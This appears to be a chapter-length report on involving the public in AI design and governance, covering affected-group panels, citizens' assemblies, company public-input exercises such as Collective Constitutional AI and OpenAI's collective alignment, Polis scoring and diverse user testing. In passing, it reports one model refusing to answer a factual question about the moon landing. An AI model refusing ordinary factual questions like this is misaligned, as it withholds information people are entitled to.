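| Automated driving: extremely low incomes | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| ABOUT ML: lay users | 3 | 3 |
| ABOUT ML: low-income communities | 7 | 5 |
| ABOUT ML: technology buyers | 5 | 5 |

Women, non-drivers and office workers represented themselves. The panels on disability, prison and youth each had only one member with direct experience, and the others were professionals or relatives. This follows the lab's rules, but a lone former prisoner has to provide all of the panel's direct experience of prison, and may find it hard to contradict a lawyer and a teacher who know many prisoners.

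Professionals bring breadth. An adviser who has helped 300 ex-prisoners apply for jobs has probably seen problems that affect only one in ten of them. But she may not know how it feels to receive the tenth automatic rejection, or what people do next without telling her. A panel with two or three professionals and two or three people with direct experience would be better than one made up entirely of either group. The Partnership on AI also advises companies to check what individuals tell them against other studies before applying it to a whole population.

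### Who may stand in for those who cannot attend?

Prisoners, small children and people with advanced dementia may be unable to come to a meeting. ECNL and SocietyInside accept proxies, people who can describe a group's experience without belonging to it, such as carers, researchers and representative organisations. They also report advice from B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, who recommends engaging the people affected first and then using intermediaries as well.

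An organiser should find out whether people cannot attend or just find the meeting inconvenient. The facilitators held the panel of people with extremely low incomes at an organisation that provided housing and job training, which made it easier for its clients to take part. A prison might allow a video call or written answers. A prison teacher can describe what she sees, but the memo should make clear that her account is second-hand.

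Stand-ins can also have interests of their own. A parent may be the best person to say which controls a small child can reach in an automated car, but parents are the other party in a dispute over whether the car should report a teenager's journeys to them. The University of Washington's youth panel consisted of a parent, an educator and a 16-year-old, and one of its main worries was that parents would see too much. On that question, the 16-year-old's evidence deserved more weight than that of the other two combined.

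Professional intermediaries also have mixed motives. Partnership on AI notes that academics may hope for research funding from a company, while civil society groups may fear for their reputation if they work with it too closely. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024), a study of the "brokers" who carry outsiders' views to machine-learning teams, argues that brokers need to do more than fit those views into engineers' existing procedures. A broker who passes on only what engineers can use right away may leave out the objection that the product should not exist.

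A newer idea is to use AI agents as synthetic participants, and a draft of the Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for Participatory and Inclusive AI* included a part on this. A language model could help a facilitator think of questions for former prisoners. But in Pitkin's terms, the model does not resemble former prisoners in the way that matters here, and none of them has asked it to act for them.

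### When members disagree

The non-drivers disagreed about safety. One feared that automated cars would make walking and cycling more dangerous. Another, who walked to work and felt that drivers nearly killed them every week, thought cars that never made such mistakes might be welcome. A vote would have been pointless, because both opinions depended on how the cars would perform. The author could learn from them that pedestrians needed reliable figures on the cars' safety.

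Other disagreements concern values or personal circumstances. One blind applicant may want to tell the software about her disability so that it can adapt the test, while another may want to hide it for fear of discrimination. The vendor could satisfy both by making disclosure optional and keeping the answer from the employer. The memo should give each member's reasons, because the vendor would learn less from a report that "the panel was divided on disclosure".

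Sometimes no design suits everyone. ECNL and SocietyInside warn that if organisers add up votes, influential groups can outweigh marginalised ones. Ranking comments by urgency allows for more detail, but developers still decide which to act on. ECNL and SocietyInside would have participants help decide how to weigh the answers. That is fairer, but a panel of three or four is too small to show what the wider group prefers, however the answers are weighted. If the choice depends on the wider group's preferences, the organiser needs a survey or input from organisations with a mandate from their members.

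Disagreements between panels are easier to miss. The women's panel wanted courts and police to take AR recordings of abuse seriously, while the panel on imprisonment feared what police would do with AR. Both could be right, but a rule that makes recordings easier to use as evidence may also encourage the police to record more. The lab analyses each panel separately, so the author has to notice the conflict and decide what to do about it. If one or two members from each panel met after the separate sessions, the people with the most at stake could discuss it themselves.

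## Citizens' panels and large-scale public input

A citizens' panel is a group of people drawn by lot to resemble a population, who learn about a subject, deliberate and give a judgment. Suppose the labour ministry wants to know whether the public, after hearing both sides, would let employers reject applicants whose CVs no human has read. The ministry cannot learn this from an open consultation, because the respondents select themselves, or from a panel of three former prisoners, which is far too small. It might learn it from a citizens' panel, if the members resemble the population.

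### Selection by lot

Political scientists such as Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, call random selection "sortition". A single lottery would not produce a balanced panel, because most people who receive an invitation ignore it. Organisers therefore usually draw lots twice:

1. They send invitations to a large random sample of addresses.
2. People who are willing to attend reply with their age, sex, education, region and other details.
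3. The organisers set quotas that match the population, such as 35 graduates in a panel of 100, and draw the members by lot from the volunteers within those quotas.

Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, shows how large an undertaking a citizens' panel can be, although it did not discuss AI. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,700 people volunteered, fewer than 6 for every 100 letters, and a second draw selected 110 of them. The assembly cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,700 a member.

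Suppose the labour ministry gets 600 volunteers for a panel of 100. Graduates make up 35 per cent of adults but 60 per cent of the volunteers (360 people), so a simple lottery would give the panel about 60 graduates. The second draw corrects this with a quota, taking 35 members from the 360 graduates and 65 from the 240 other volunteers. A graduate then has about a 10 per cent chance of a seat and a non-graduate about 27 per cent, which makes up for the different rates at which the two groups volunteered.

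Each extra quota makes volunteers' chances of selection more uneven. If only one young man from a rural region volunteers and the quotas require one, he is certain to get a seat. In 2021 Bailey Flanigan, Ariel Procaccia and others published an algorithm that keeps volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

Quotas cannot correct for a difference that nobody measures. Suppose half of all adults distrust the government, and 2 per cent of them accept an invitation to join a panel, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else. A third of the volunteers will then distrust the government, rather than half. Quotas for age and sex will leave that share about the same unless distrust is much more common in some age groups or in one sex.

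Organisers can set a quota for an attitude if they know how common it is in the population. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how worried they were about climate change, then selected members so that the mix of answers matched a national poll. But no quota can represent people who would never give up a weekend to discuss policy with strangers, because none of them volunteer. Paying participants and covering their childcare and travel costs brings in some people who want to come but otherwise couldn't. It does little to attract people who think the exercise is pointless, and they may have had unusually bad experiences of government or software.

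Even with perfect selection, chance gives a vote in a random group of 100 a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the ministry's panel voted 55 to 45 for automated rejections, a second panel might easily vote the other way. The ministry would learn more from the members' reasons, or from a lopsided vote.

### Public deliberation in Montreal and Belgium

The University of Montreal presented the first draft of the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in November 2017. The draft had seven principles: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. During 2018, more than 500 citizens, experts and other stakeholders discussed it, many of them in workshops at public libraries. The organisers gave participants short scenarios set in 2025, on subjects such as health care, education, work and policing, because most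 people find it easier to discuss a specific case than an abstract principle such as autonomy.

The final version of December 2018 had ten principles. Solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development were new, equity replaced justice, and knowledge no longer had its own principle. The text changed much more than the EU guidelines did after their consultation, when mergers removed four requirements and one was added. However, the university's team decided which ideas to adopt, so the process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

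People signed up for the Montreal workshops, so these were not a citizens' panel in the strict sense. Residents who attend a library workshop on AI ethics are probably more interested in the subject, and better educated, than their neighbours. As in an open consultation, this bias matters less for finding gaps in a draft than it would for measuring opinion.

Belgium's foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel of 60 people, chosen by lot, for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium chaired the meetings of EU ministers. The members heard from experts and wrote recommendations on AI in Europe. Negotiators had agreed on the content of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, before the panel had finished. The panel therefore came too late to change the Act, the most important text on its subject, but it could still influence how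 governments carried out the law or what they did next.

A panel in Paris shows what better timing can achieve, though on another subject. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues describe in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* how the city's permanent citizens' assembly wrote a bill on homelessness, which the city council adopted in July 2024. Members began with 43 ideas. In three meetings with politicians and civil servants, they combined, changed or dropped some of these and agreed on the wording of 20 measures. The council had written the assembly's role into its own rules in 2021, and it promised to review progress after a year.

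The chapter on Paris is by the founder of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, and it barely covers the ideas that were dropped. Still, the members were present when officials objected to their proposals, and they approved the final bill unanimously. More often, a panel's involvement ends when it submits its report. For rules on hiring software, the labour ministry could copy the Paris procedure at little cost by inviting panel members to the meetings where its lawyers turn recommendations into clauses.

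### Companies ask the public

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked large groups of people how chatbots and other AI systems should behave. Few of these exercises meet the definition of a citizens' panel, because some did not choose participants at random and others included no discussion.

| Exercise | People | Countries | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project), 2023 | 1,002 | United States | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them |
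| Meta's Community Forum, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Discuss which principles should guide chatbots |
| Meta's Community Forum, October 2024 | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Discuss how AI agents should treat users and use what they know about them |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Rank a chatbot's possible replies |
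| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 | India, United States | Discuss what AI agents should be allowed to do |

#### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. A model picks which of two possible replies better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses these choices to adjust the model's behaviour. Anthropic's staff chose the principles in use in 2023, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write the list instead.

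A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The company did not track race, so Huang and colleagues could not set a quota for it. They also excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given confused answers in a trial. They thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about two in five had not, and AI can still affect them, for example when an employer's software rejects their job applications.

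Participants voted on short statements and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants contributed 1,127. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not bring about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275. It then chose the statements with the broadest support and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

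About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and its principles more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, particularly disability. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

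These results show that a public constitution need not make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such constitutions, pointed out the same gap. The constitution also didn't explain how to resolve conflicts between principles, so this was left to the model.

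In its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added one principle, an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and credited the public exercise. The principle is a small part of a constitution with 95 ideas, but it changed a product that many people used, and the stereotype test gave Anthropic a reason to adopt it.

### How Polis finds statements that different groups like

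The participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to one another's statements. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where it informed national rules on ride-sharing. A simple count of the votes would let the largest faction choose every statement, so the software first sorts participants into groups that voted alike. To do this, it fills in missing votes, places everyone on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and looks for clusters.

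The software then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

The statement's score is the product of these estimates for all the groups. Suppose Polis has divided 100 people into groups of 80 and 20, and everyone votes on two statements about hiring software.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | People who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
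| Employers may let software reject applicants | 72 agree: 73/82 = 0.89 | 4 agree: 5/22 = 0.23 | 76 | 0.20 |
| Employers must tell applicants that software ranks them | 56 agree: 57/82 = 0.70 | 14 agree: 15/22 = 0.68 | 70 | 0.47 |

More people agree with the statement about rejection, but the statement about telling applicants scores more than twice as high because both groups like it. If all 20 people in the small group had opposed automated rejection, its score could not have exceeded 1/22, or about 0.05, even if everyone in the large group had supported it.

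*Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains why the formula adds 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator. With no votes, the estimate is one half, and the software never divides by zero. After a single vote in favour, the estimate is two thirds, which is more sensible than 100 per cent. The adjustment hardly matters once hundreds of people have voted.

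For the public constitution, Polis sorted participants into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This made the cut-off score 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent agreement in each to pass. This method favours rules that few people object to, such as being honest, over rules that settle a dispute.

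#### Problems with the score

The result depends on how the software groups participants. If it had put all 100 people in the example into one group, automated rejection would have scored 0.75 and telling applicants 0.70, reversing their order. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the choice of clustering method therefore needs care.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on any single division of participants into groups. People who disagree about privacy may not be the same people who disagree about free speech, so one set of groups can miss a dispute. They also show that multiplying the groups' approval rates can reward lopsided support. Suppose there are groups of 70 and 30 people, and two statements that 60 people each approve. If 60 per cent of each group approve the first statement, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the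 small group but only 30 of the 70 people in the large group approve the second, the product is 0.43. Polis would therefore score the second statement higher, even though most of the larger group did not support it.

Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, uses the lowest approval rate among the groups instead of the product of their rates. This avoids the lopsided result, but the organisers usually define the groups in advance, so Remesh still divides participants in only one way.

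Blair and colleagues propose dividing participants in many different ways. To score a statement about privacy, for example, they would split participants by whether they approve a statement about free speech, and see how well the privacy statement does in both groups. They would repeat this for every other statement and average the results. In their tests on real votes, the new scores changed much less than Polis's when many votes were missing. This is useful in practice because people on these platforms usually vote on only a small share of the statements.

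### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has come closest to running citizens' panels. Its forums use Deliberative Polling, a method in which a random sample of people answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the subject and answers the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designs and runs the forums with Meta.

Participants in Meta's forums first read briefing materials. They then meet by video in groups of about ten, where software moderates the conversation and manages speaking turns. Between discussions they question a panel of experts. Meta offers equipment, an internet connection and childcare to those who need them. The first forum, on climate misinformation in 2022, had 257 participants, and the next, on bullying in virtual worlds, had more than 6,000 from 32 countries.

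The 2023 forum on chatbots had 166 small groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The groups considered proposals under ten questions, including whether chatbots should remember past conversations or seem human, and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Control groups in each country answered the surveys without deliberating, which lets researchers distinguish the effect of the discussions from that of the week's news.

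Broxmeyer (2024) reports for Meta, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, that participants' opinions moved by up to 20.5 per cent on some questions. After deliberating, most participants accepted both chatbots that seem human and those that use earlier conversations, as long as people are informed. In every country, a majority thought AI had had a positive effect, and that majority grew during the forum.

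The last finding deserves some suspicion because Meta sells AI products, helps write the briefing materials and decides which questions to ask. People may have become more positive because they understood AI better, or because the materials and experts made it look better, and a control group cannot separate these explanations. A company can also easily meet the condition "as long as people are informed" by putting a notice in a settings menu that few users open.

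Meta's use of the results is harder to establish. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta says the forum informed its approach to chatbot memory, its notices to users about AI, and a decision to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default. It does not identify any proposal that it rejected. The memory finding also supported something a company with a chatbot would probably have wanted anyway. Meta is more specific about the forum on bullying, which it says contributed directly to the addition of "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces.

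The 2024 forum moved to five countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Participants preferred AI agents that fit their culture or region over standardised ones, and favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* also announces that Meta will publish more about how it uses results, and that the lab will call participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what happened to their input, a call that participants in the panel on automated driving never received.

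In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* states that outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, which partly addresses the worry about who writes them. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, though less so if the user had to approve each action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them from location or language.

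Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings but names no product that changed because of them. With six companies involved, each can leave it to the others to act. Stanford's lab has announced a larger forum for 2026, with more companies.

Opinions differ between countries, so the size of each country's sample matters as well as the total. If the 2023 participants were evenly divided, each country had about 386, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The five countries of 2024 had about 177 each, with a margin of 7 points. These samples are large enough to show that most people want to be told when they are dealing with AI, but they provide almost no information about smaller groups such as religious minorities in India or disabled people in Nigeria.

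### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, and compared their views with the Model Spec. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, without asking them to read the Model Spec. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request and gave reasons. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

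The 80 per cent figure is less reassuring than it seems because OpenAI chose the requests and the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec, a problem OpenAI acknowledges. Participants also judged the replies on their own, without discussing them or hearing from experts, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a citizens' panel.

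Researchers and a language model then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one amendment clarified that the models may write political material for a broad audience, on any topic or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular readers, which the company rejected because it could enable large-scale individual political targeting. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this in principle but postponed it pending more research and product work, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports.

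The refusal on political targeting was reasonable. A person who ranks replies one at a time can see that a tailored message is useful to her, but not what ten million such messages would do to an election. OpenAI also gave its reasons publicly, which few organisers of consultations do. It delayed allowing erotica, but two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce it for verified adults (Fortune, 2025). The public's preference, the company's existing intention and competition from rival chatbots all favoured allowing it, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the survey contributed to the decision.

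OpenAI did not show participants the final amendments. It could have shown them the proposed wording and the main objections to it, then asked whether the wording matched what they had meant.

#### CoVal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset from the same study that records why people preferred some replies to others. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the full version contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request.

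In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype, and the short version includes both criteria. They also approved of stating a clear moral objection and of keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. These two criteria are in tension, and the short version omits them, so a developer who used only that version would not know that people had wanted both.

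Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new replies with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When the criteria gave one reply a higher score than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores were much better at predicting the group's combined ranking, which they matched in about three quarters of comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of dominant views among the participants.

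In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That is an ambitious goal for a method in which the company chooses the questions, interprets the answers and makes the decision.

### When the harm falls on a minority

If screen-reader users make up 1 per cent of applicants, even a representative sample of 1,000, about the size of several of the company exercises, would include only about ten of them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a related objection to Collective Constitutional AI, which it calls a kind of majority rule.

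The objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right, because Huang and colleagues used the Polis score to stop a majority from deciding everything. But Polis protects groups that vote alike across many statements, so it may not protect people who share a disability or a criminal record and have little else in common.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposal that applicants should take a timed online test. 900 agree, but all ten screen-reader users disagree, because time runs out before their software has read the questions aloud. If Polis divides the participants into two groups of 500, with 450 agreements in each, the proposal scores 451/502 × 451/502, or 0.81. That would have been high enough for the public constitution. If the organisers instead treat the ten as a separate group, the score is 901/992 × 1/12, or 0.08.

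The votes are the same in both cases, so whether the objection counts depends on which groups the organisers choose to compare. They can choose sensibly only if they already know that timed tests cause trouble for people who use screen readers. A small panel of affected people is a better way to find that out than a larger random sample.

There is still a good case for asking the whole population. Employers are a minority too, and few people would let them decide alone how much inconvenience a rejected applicant should put up with. Rules on hiring affect everyone through prices, taxes or slower recruitment. The majority may also care about a harm once they hear about it. A member of a citizens' panel who had never thought about screen readers could change her mind after a blind applicant described the test, whereas someone clicking through statements on a website would probably never hear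 the argument.

The ministry should therefore ask a panel drawn from a cross-section of the public how much delay they would accept to give everyone extra time, and have blind applicants speak to the panel as witnesses. If the law already entitles disabled applicants to extra time, the panel should not be able to vote to remove it.

Recruiting 100 extra screen-reader users for a large survey would show, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of them object. The ministry would still have to decide how much weight to give a serious objection from 1 per cent of applicants against a mild preference among the rest.

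## Testing with people of varied backgrounds

Diverse user testing means testing a system with people chosen to differ in ways that may affect how well it works for them, and reporting the results by group. A vendor of software that ranks job applicants might recruit people who use screen readers, have long career gaps or hold foreign degrees, along with some who fit none of these descriptions. Each would upload a CV and fill in the employer's form. The vendor would record who finished, how long they took, and how the software ranked people with comparable qualifications.

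The differences that matter depend on the system. An applicant's accent may affect software that scores recorded interviews, but not software that reads only text. The vendor has to choose the groups before testing starts, so it can overlook one. A panel of people with direct experience can suggest groups to include.

Three other activities look similar and answer different questions.

| Activity | Who takes part | What they do | What the organiser learns |
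|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse user testing | People chosen for relevant differences | Use the system for a realistic task | Whether it works worse for some groups |
| Ordinary usability testing | A handful of typical users | Use the system for a realistic task | Which faults in the interface are common |
| Rating a model's answers | Raters, usually paid | Score replies, often to other people's requests | How people judge the replies |
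| Public fault-finding | Anyone who accepts an invitation | Try to make the system fail | Which failures are possible |

Someone who tries to make a system fail can show that a failure is possible, but not how often an ordinary applicant would run into it. Most of the experiments described below concern rating or fault-finding, which researchers can run online with hundreds of people, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about user testing.

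### Why an average is not enough

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, is the best-known demonstration that developers should report results by group. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of the faces in one standard set of test photographs and 86.2 per cent in another. They built a new set, balanced by gender and skin type, and tested three commercial systems on it. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7 per cent, and no higher than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

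An average error rate could hide this. Suppose a system misclassifies 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and, for simplicity, 0.8 per cent of everybody else. If darker-skinned women appear in 5 per cent of the test photographs, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 34.7 + 0.95 × 0.8, or about 2.5 per cent, and the vendor can advertise 97.5 per cent accuracy. If they appear in 25 per cent, the overall rate is 9.3 per cent.

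Reporting by gender alone would also understate the problem. With equal numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women, the overall error rate for women would be about 18 per cent, roughly half the rate for darker-skinned women, the group the system served worst.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies from the first audit (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii) on the same photographs and found that their overall error rates had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had overall error rates of 8.66 and 6.60 per cent, and rates of 31.37 and 22.50 per cent for darker-skinned women.

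The contrast suggests that public criticism worked, although the companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the three named companies knew what kind of test to expect. The follow-up shows that a company can reduce errors for the group its system serves worst while improving overall accuracy.

### How many testers, and from which group?

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of a group. One tester from the group escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* testers all escape it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them meets the fault is therefore:

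1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an upload form fails for 30 per cent of screen-reader users, who make up 5 per cent of all users, a tester drawn at random has a 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 chance of encountering the fault. With 20 random testers, the chance that at least one encounters it is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or 26 per cent. With five screen-reader users as testers, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

The table shows the same comparison for rarer and more common faults, again where the fault affects only one group and that group makes up 5 per cent of users.

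| Share of the group affected | Chance with 20 random testers | Chance with 5 from the group | Random testers needed for a 95% chance | Testers from the group needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 598 | 29 |
| 30% | 26% | 83% | 199 | 9 |
| 50% | 40% | 97% | 119 | 5 |

The formula assumes that the testers are independent, so that one tester's result doesn't help predict another's. A vendor could easily break this assumption by recruiting all five through one club whose members use the same screen reader. If the fault depends on the brand of screen reader, either all five will encounter it or none will, and the chance of finding it drops from 83 per cent to 30 per cent.

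It also assumes that testers notice and report the faults they meet. If only half of those who meet the fault do so, *p* is effectively 15 per cent and the chance of finding the fault with five testers is 56 per cent. Testers cannot detect some faults. A blind applicant whose CV uploads smoothly cannot tell that the software has read it as a blank page, so the vendor has to check what the software did with each CV as well as asking testers about their experience.

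If none of five testers from a group encounters a fault, the vendor can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault affects less than about 45 per cent of the group.

Measuring a difference between groups takes many more people than finding a fault. Suppose the software misreads 10 per cent of most applicants' CVs and 20 per cent of those from blind applicants. The vendor would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. If it wanted separate results for every combination of two genders, four ethnic groups and three age bands, it would have 24 groups and need 4,800 testers.

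Twenty-four comparisons can also produce false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference that does not exist, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. The vendor should decide beforehand which few comparisons matter most, and retest any other surprising result with new people before acting on it.

### Programmers' backgrounds and biased data

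A vendor might hope to hire a more varied team instead of recruiting testers of varied backgrounds. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran a relevant field experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?*. About 400 programmers each wrote an algorithm to predict how well people would do in a maths test, using biographical details of the kind found on a job application. Most were taking a university machine-learning course and did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

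Each algorithm then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also changed a person's gender in the data, left everything else alone, and checked whether the prediction changed. They had assigned the programmers at random to four conditions:

- training data with realistic gaps in whom it covered;
- training data without those gaps;
- the data with gaps, plus a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
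- the data with gaps, plus the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for them.

Most of the bias came from the data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from programmers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter and less by reducing bias. Programmers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of programmers who received only the reminder.

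Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who did well on a psychological test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. The finding is weaker for Black and Latino programmers, who made up only about 5 per cent of the sample. That was roughly 20 people spread over four conditions, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference for them.

Averaging predictions across genders also improved accuracy, because two men's errors tended to resemble each other more than a man's and a woman's did. If two programmers' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a fifth at a hypothetical correlation of 0.6. A mixed pair can thus be more accurate than two men even if the woman is no less biased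 than either of them.

This supports a modest form of the argument from knowledge, but averaging cannot remove an error that everybody shares. If all the training data leaves out people who never applied for a certain kind of job, algorithms written by men and by women may both misjudge them. A vendor of hiring software would probably help applicants more by checking the data than by changing who writes the code. Neither step would reveal that the upload form doesn't work with a screen reader.

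### Who judges a chatbot's answers

Chatbot tests rely on people to judge whether replies are acceptable, and these people often disagree. To study this disagreement, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected an unusually large number of judgments. In their more detailed set, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104.

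Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation. The remaining pool of 104 included 23 Black raters. If a developer drew three people from it at random, there would be a 47 per cent chance that none of them was Black. With five people, the chance would be 28 per cent.

The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, and in 4 per cent the reverse happened. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have spotted violations that other people would not recognise. A majority verdict can also hide a minority's concern. If all 23 Black raters had called a reply unsafe, the other 81 could still have outvoted them.

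A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic differences affect judgments more than others, and that raters from varied backgrounds disagree more. They also warned that some disagreement comes from mistakes, badly designed tasks or confusing conversations. If two groups disagree, a developer should read some of the conversations before concluding that the groups hold different values.

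The people who rated those conversations had not taken part in them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) came closer to user testing by letting people write their own requests. In late 2023, 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They first filled in a survey about their background and how they thought AI should behave. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four models' replies on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they rated highest. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community.

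Most participants agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Background somewhat influenced which subjects people raised, but each subject came up among people of many backgrounds. A developer could not safely assume, for instance, that only religious users would ask about religion.

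Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, matching each sample to the country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world they ran 33 separate national studies, so that countries with many online workers would not dominate. Even so, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. Few datasets link people's backgrounds to their judgments in such detail, and researchers still rely on this one. For example, *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it in experiments on adapting models to individual users.

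### Matching testers to the group concerned

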